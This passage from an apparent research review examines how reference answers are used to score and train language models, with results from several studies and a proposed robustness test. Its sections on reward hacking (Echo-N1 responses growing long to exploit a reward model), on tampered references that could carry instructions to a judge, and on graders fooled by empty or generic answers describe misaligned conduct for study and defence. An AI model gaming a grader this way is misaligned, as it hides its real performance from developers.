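| Next-chapter prediction | Novels | Novelists | Fall in perplexity | Summarised the story for the prompts | Trained plans beat untrained ones 11 to 6 |
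| RefEval | Reference answers | DeepSeek-V3 | The model in training, as judge | Wrote the answers for SFT and for judging | The reference added 5.6 points (Llama, AlpacaEval) |
| Universal Declaration | Statement of values | People | None (planted contradictions) | Wrote every question and answer | DPO did no better than SFT |
| CAPS, legal version | Statutes | Legislators | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Wrote the prompts and scored the responses | Gained 6.6 points on PLawBench |
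| Wikipedia claim checking | Encyclopaedia articles | Volunteers | Share of claims supported | Split responses into claims | Error rate on biographies 8.3 points lower than with confidence scores |
| Contradiction test | Web pages | Many authors | Qwen3-32B | Checked every response | Hallucination rate on long answers fell by 24.4 points |

### Who still supplies the judgment

None of these runs needed people to compare responses. Only next-chapter prediction used neither human preferences nor a stronger model for scoring, because its scorer was a frozen copy of the starting model. But that model had already been through its developer's post-training, which probably included preference data.

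BLEUBERI comes next, because BLEU itself contains no judgment about quality. Chang and colleagues think the human answers in their dataset probably helped it outperform answers written entirely by models. They did not train on the human answers alone, so it is unknown how well BLEU would work without model-written references.

In RefAlign, RLVRR and RefEval, the strong model still influences the scores, but by writing answers instead of judging responses. This change is useful because a developer can read and correct the answers before training, and can use one answer to score any number of responses. A judge's mistakes depend on which responses it is given, so nobody can check them all in advance.

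In CAPS and the contradiction test, by contrast, people wrote most of the reference text, but a strong model decided how it applied to each response. In the Universal Declaration experiment, Mixtral even wrote both responses in every preference pair.

### How researchers varied the text

The simplest way to test whether a method depends on good references is to have a different author write them. In the RefEval experiment, weaker references lowered the AlpacaEval score by 28.7 points. In BLEUBERI, the gap between the best and worst sources was 10.7 points, and in RLVRR, changing the author lowered the score by 2.2 points. We can't use these figures to rank the methods by robustness, because each experiment also changed something else. Shi and colleagues also changed the SFT data, Gemini's answers in BLEUBERI were unusually long, and RLVRR's new author also wrote new checks. Jiang and colleagues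 did find that changing the author hurt SFT about as much as it hurt scoring against references.

RefAlign's safety experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the reference text used for scoring, because both runs started from the same model and neither did SFT on the references. The model won 48% of harmlessness comparisons when the references were Llama-3.3-70B's answers and 14% when they came from the original dataset. When Zhao and colleagues used another formula for the advantage, the figures were 28% and 20%, a difference of only six wins on the 83-question test. The apparent effect of the text therefore depended heavily on the formula. The prompts may also have differed between runs, since the original dataset could supply references only where it had a safe response.

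Adding references has had small effects. RLVRR gained 0.4 points from using three references instead of one. BLEU's agreement with people rose as Chang and colleagues added references, but they always added them in the same order, starting with Gemini and DeepSeek and then adding o4-mini, Claude and Qwen-Max. Claude's answers had given better agreement than Gemini's when each was used as the only reference, so some of the rise may come from which models wrote the later references rather than from the number of references.

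No training study changed only the length. Gemini's long answers did badly in BLEUBERI, but they also differed from the other answers in style and content. A cleaner test would have one author write the same facts in 150 words and in 450 words.

Researchers have carefully tested false references only with judges. Lee and colleagues did not train a model on the judges' verdicts, so it is unknown how much of the judges' error a trained model would learn.

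### Faults that training studies have not tested

None of the training experiments in the table deliberately used references that were off-topic, partly wrong, outdated or tampered with. The likely effects differ.

A model might still learn a general style from reference answers to unrelated prompts, because BLEU would give credit for common words, a similar length and similar headings. A judge might ignore such a reference, as Krumdick and colleagues found when they gave judges answers to other questions.

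A partly wrong reference may do less harm in scoring than in SFT. Suppose a reference about a treaty is accurate except that it gives the year as 1949 instead of 1951. SFT trains the model to write 1949. A scorer can reward that year only if the model produces it. If all eight sampled responses say 1951, they all lose roughly the same credit, and their ranking hardly changes. But if two of them say 1949, those two gain an advantage. Scoring is therefore most likely to reinforce errors the model already makes sometimes.

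Outdated references are more dangerous than scattered mistakes because their errors are consistent. If a country has a new president, every old reference will name the previous one. The model being trained may also have learned the old name, so many of its responses would match those references.

Tampering could be hard to notice. If someone altered 50 of 10,000 references to recommend a particular medicine, the average benchmark score would barely change, so the developer would have to test questions about that medicine to find the problem. If a judge compares the responses, the altered reference also becomes part of the judge's prompt and could contain instructions about which response to choose.

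### A full test of robustness

Like the experiment suggested for RefEval, a full test would change only the text that the scorer uses:

1. Train one starting model with SFT and keep it for every run.
2. Sample eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts and save them, so that every scorer ranks the same responses.
3. Have people check a reference answer for each prompt.
4. Replace one true claim with a plausible false one in 25%, 50% and then 100% of the references, without changing their length or layout.
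5. Train a separate copy of the model with DPO on the pairs from each version.
6. Add three controls: a reference for a different prompt but of similar length and layout, a random choice of winner, and a judge that sees no reference.

The DPO settings should also stay fixed. Shi and colleagues tried several values of β between 0.005 and 0.1 and compared each method at its best value. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but choosing β again for each damaged set of references could hide some of the damage. Developers could choose β once with intact references, using prompts that are not in the final test.

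The final test needs at least two measures: how often people prefer the trained model's response to the starting model's in a blind comparison, and how often the trained model repeats the false claims when asked about them. The figures below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Scorer's text (invented figures) | BLEU: win rate | BLEU: false claims repeated | Judge: win rate | Judge: false claims repeated |
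|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact reference | 60% | 5% | 68% | 4% |
| False claim in 25% of references | 60% | 7% | 67% | 8% |
| False claim in 50% of references | 59% | 9% | 66% | 12% |
| False claim in all references | 58% | 13% | 64% | 20% |
| Reference for a different prompt | 56% | 5% | 61% | 4% |
| No reference | – | – | 62% | 4% |
| Random winner | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |

In this example, BLEU gains 10 points over a random winner with the right reference and 6 with the wrong one. The share of the gain that depends on having the right reference is

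$$\frac{W_{\text{intact}}-W_{\text{mismatched}}}{W_{\text{intact}}-W_{\text{random}}}=\frac{60-56}{60-50}=0.4$$

where W is the win rate. The other 60% would come from features that answers to different prompts share, such as length and layout. For the judge, the more useful comparison is with the run that had no reference, which shows that an intact reference adds 6 points.

The example also shows that a preference benchmark alone can miss false claims. When every reference contains a false claim, the judge-trained model still wins 64% of comparisons, more often than the model trained without references. But it repeats the false claims five times as often as the model trained on intact references.

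The table describes 12 training runs, or 36 if each is repeated three times. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 56% one takes about 2,400 comparisons per model at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. People could judge a sample, and a language model unrelated to the reference writers could judge the rest. The same design would work for outdated references, different lengths and tampering with a single topic.

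The effect of model size also needs testing, because the main training studies used models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models might benefit less. Llama-3.1-70B gained only 0.3 points as a judge when given a reference, and a model that already writes better than its references gains little from resembling them. But a larger model might also be better at using a reference to check facts without copying its style. One version of the test should therefore use references from a model weaker than the one being trained.

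### Biases of length, layout and style

Each scorer rewards something besides quality, but the direction varies:

| Scorer | Length | Layout and style | Valid but different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Towards the reference's length | Rewards shared symbols and phrases | Penalises other wording or content |
| BERTScore recall | Towards longer responses | Rewards similar wording | Accepts many paraphrases, but not other content |
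| RLVRR | Into a range taken from the reference | Rewards the reference's layout directly | Penalises synonyms and a different order |
| Probability of the next chapter | No fixed direction | Rewards whatever helps predict the text | Penalises plans for another good story |
| Judge with RefEval's prompt | Against content beyond the reference | Depends partly on the judge's own taste | Can accept them, but favours resemblance |
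| Claim checking | Shorter with a share, longer with a count | Ignores both | Accepts any claim the sources support |

BLEU gives higher scores to responses close in length to the reference, which explains some but not all of its success. Chang and colleagues found that neither of its two components, n-gram precision and the brevity penalty, agreed well with human judgments on its own. When they combined BLEU with ROUGE-L, using the same five references, the trained model's average fell from 44.2 to 41.6.

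Training with BLEU had no consistent effect on response length. On the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 686 tokens after BLEU training, compared with 554 after training with a reward model and 947 after SFT. With Llama-3.1-8B, BLEU gave the shortest responses, at 578 tokens, and the reward model gave the longest, at 764. The references had at most 512 tokens, so copying their length does not fully explain SFT's average of 947 on Qwen. Repetition may be part of the reason, since the SFT model also repeated short phrases more often than the other two.

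A learned reward model can be more biased towards heavy formatting than a reference. After training with one, Qwen2.5-7B used formatting such as headings or bold type in 86% to 98% of responses, depending on the benchmark. After BLEU training, the range was 51% to 93%. The 51% was on MT-Bench, where the responses were also shortest, which suggests that the BLEU-trained model adjusted its layout to the prompt more than the other did. Removing references would therefore not necessarily remove the bias.

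It is harder to avoid penalising valid alternatives when the reference text is a single answer, though the choice of metric makes some difference. When Zhao and colleagues tested ways of picking the best of four responses, METEOR's picks for Zephyr-7B won 14% of comparisons with a reward model's picks and lost 36%. BERTScore, which is better at recognising paraphrases, nearly tied with the reward model on the same prompts.

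Mathematics is a more direct test because a problem can be solved correctly in many ways. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 mathematics problems, once with a reward for a correct final answer and once with RLVRR. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 46.1 before training to 51.9 with the final-answer reward and 51.1 with RLVRR. Penalising other routes to the answer apparently did little harm, but the tests checked only final answers, so they do not show whether the model could still solve a problem in several ways.

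Sampling five responses to each open-ended prompt and keeping the best raised RLVRR's average from 31.1 to 33.2 and the reward model's from 28.8 to 30.8. The extra samples should have helped RLVRR less if it had made the five responses nearly identical. This is reassuring, but like the earlier Self-BLEU scores, it does not measure variety in ideas.

### Habits of the model that wrote the text

Scoring can bring a model's responses close in meaning to its references without forcing it to copy them word for word. Jiang and colleagues measured the similarity in meaning between responses and GPT-4o-mini's references. The SFT model was slightly closer on training prompts (0.85 versus 0.84 for RLVRR), but RLVRR was closer on new prompts (0.78 versus 0.76).

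They interpret this as better generalisation. That may be right, since a good answer to a new prompt should resemble another good answer. But the same result would appear if the model had learned more of GPT-4o-mini's general habits from RLVRR, such as which points to mention and how cautious to be. Measuring similarity to one author cannot distinguish these explanations. Comparing the responses with equally good answers by several unrelated authors would help, because better content should make the responses more similar to all of those answers.

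These habits can inflate a benchmark score when the benchmark's judge favors them. Suppose a judge prefers the trained model's response with probability σ(q + s), where q is its advantage in quality and s is its advantage from style. If q is 0.2 and s is 0, the trained model wins 55% of comparisons. If it also learned a style from its references that raises s to 0.4, it wins 65%. Two-thirds of its lead over 50% would then come from style.

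Of the main cases, RLVRR is the most exposed to judge bias, because OpenAI models wrote the references and judged four of the five benchmarks. In BLEUBERI, the judge was also an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the best of the purely model-written references. Its answers led Claude's by only 0.5 points, so this is very weak evidence of bias. RefAlign and the main RefEval runs are less exposed, because their references and judges came from different developers.

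Comparing scoring with SFT on the same references cancels some of the bias, because both models learn from the same author. Some bias remains if one method brings the model closer to that author's style, which could happen, judging by the similarity figures. Judges from several developers and blind human comparisons would together be a better check.

### Reward hacking with a reference answer

A reference might make reward hacking harder by giving the scorer something fixed to compare against. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echo-N1* while training a 32-billion-parameter model for emotional conversation. One of their scorers was WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that they had further trained on preference pairs. In one run, the reward was WorldPM's score for the response. In the other, the reward was WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the response was better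 than a high-quality reference answer.

Without the reference, reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples, when the reward rose quickly and the responses became much longer. With the reference, hacking still began, but later, after about 4,000 samples, and the reward rose more smoothly. This appears to compare single runs, so the exact delay may not mean much.

The reference could not solve the problem because it is the same for every response to a prompt. In the usual formula for reward models, the probability that response y beats reference t is σ(s(y) − s(t)), where s is the reward model's score. Subtracting the same s(t) from every response's score leaves their order unchanged. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the longest one still ranks first.

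The comparison does change the spacing between scores. If the reference scores 2 and three responses score 3, 6 and 10, their probabilities of beating it are about 0.73, 0.98 and 1.00. Going from 6 to 10 adds 4 points to the raw score but less than 0.02 to the probability, so making a long answer even longer gains less. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo some of this benefit.

Zhang and colleagues also found that yes-or-no rewards delayed hacking, which fits the same explanation. Once every response in a group beats the reference, each gets a reward of 1 and all the advantages are zero, so training on that prompt no longer pushes the model to add more words.

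Their own scorer was a language model that reasoned about the conversation before comparing the response with the reference. It did not show the same sudden rise in reward, but it was less accurate than WorldPM on a test set of preference pairs (93.3% compared with 98.0%). Agreement with preference labels therefore did not predict which scorer would be harder to exploit. One likely reason is that the preferred answers in the training data were usually longer, so WorldPM could do well on similar pairs by favoring longer answers.

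Echo-N1 suggests using a reference as an answer to beat. For the main training, the team chose Gemini-2.5-Pro answers rated a middling 3 out of 5 and rewarded the model for beating them. A response did not need to resemble the reference, which may reduce the penalty for good answers that take another approach. Echo-N1 does not show that references can replace preference labels, since both scorers learned from preference pairs.

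### A metric that improved without a visible benefit

Some reference texts show how people write in general instead of answering a particular prompt. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) used 86 Chinese college entrance exam essays this way. "AI flavor" refers to habits that make text sound machine-written, such as overusing the Chinese equivalent of "not only … but even more". That pattern appeared 3.24 times per 1,000 words in model outputs and 0.12 times in the essays.

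Qian tested whether making text sound more like human speech would improve it. A program read each text aloud and measured its pauses, speed and changes in pitch. The reward was higher when these were closer to the values for human writing. Using this reward to choose among a small model's outputs reduced the average distance from those values from 2.284 to 1.711. But in blind comparisons, a human rater preferred the better-scoring text in only 8 of 16 pairs, and an AI judge in 9 of 16.

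Qian concludes that the metric measured something readers do not notice. This is plausible, but 16 pairs are too few to establish it. A result of 9 out of 16 is compatible with a true preference rate between about 33% and 77%. The judge had been very good at telling human text from model text, but comparing two outputs from the same small model is harder.

Another reward combined 18 features of the text, such as repetition and sentence patterns, and measured how far each was from its usual value in human writing. Qian chose the weights to match an AI judge's preferences. In 62.5% of comparisons on new prompts, the judge preferred the highest-scoring text to the lowest-scoring one, which was also within the range expected by chance. The judge's explanations often mentioned coherence and factual accuracy, which the 18 features did not measure. A feature can be useful for detecting AI-written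 text and still be a poor target for training, because changing it does not fix the other differences.

Training directly on the judge's choices worked better, but created another problem. After DPO on 240 pairs, the model's median output was 75 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300. The preferred text had been the shorter one in 68% of the pairs. Qian reduced the problem by adding an ordinary next-word loss on the preferred text:

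$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{w}{|y^+|}\log \pi(y^+\mid x)$$

The weight w controls how strongly the model learns to reproduce the preferred text. With w = 0.1, the median length recovered to 213 characters according to the paper's text, or 156 in its table. The judge preferred this model to the original in 77% of 24 comparisons, counting ties as half. The same judge had labelled the training pairs, so the result mainly shows that the model learned the judge's preferences. A similar addition had restored readability in the 2017 experiment that trained a news summarization model on ROUGE.

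### Graders that accept empty answers

Some graders have accepted responses that contained only a punctuation mark or a generic opening such as "Let's solve this step by step", even though they had a correct reference to compare against. A model that produces such a response during training can earn the full reward without attempting the task.

Training the grader on many empty and generic responses labelled as wrong has greatly reduced these errors. A simple program can also reject a response that contains no answer before it reaches the grader. Developers can test for the problem with little effort by submitting the same few meaningless responses to every prompt and counting how many the grader accepts.
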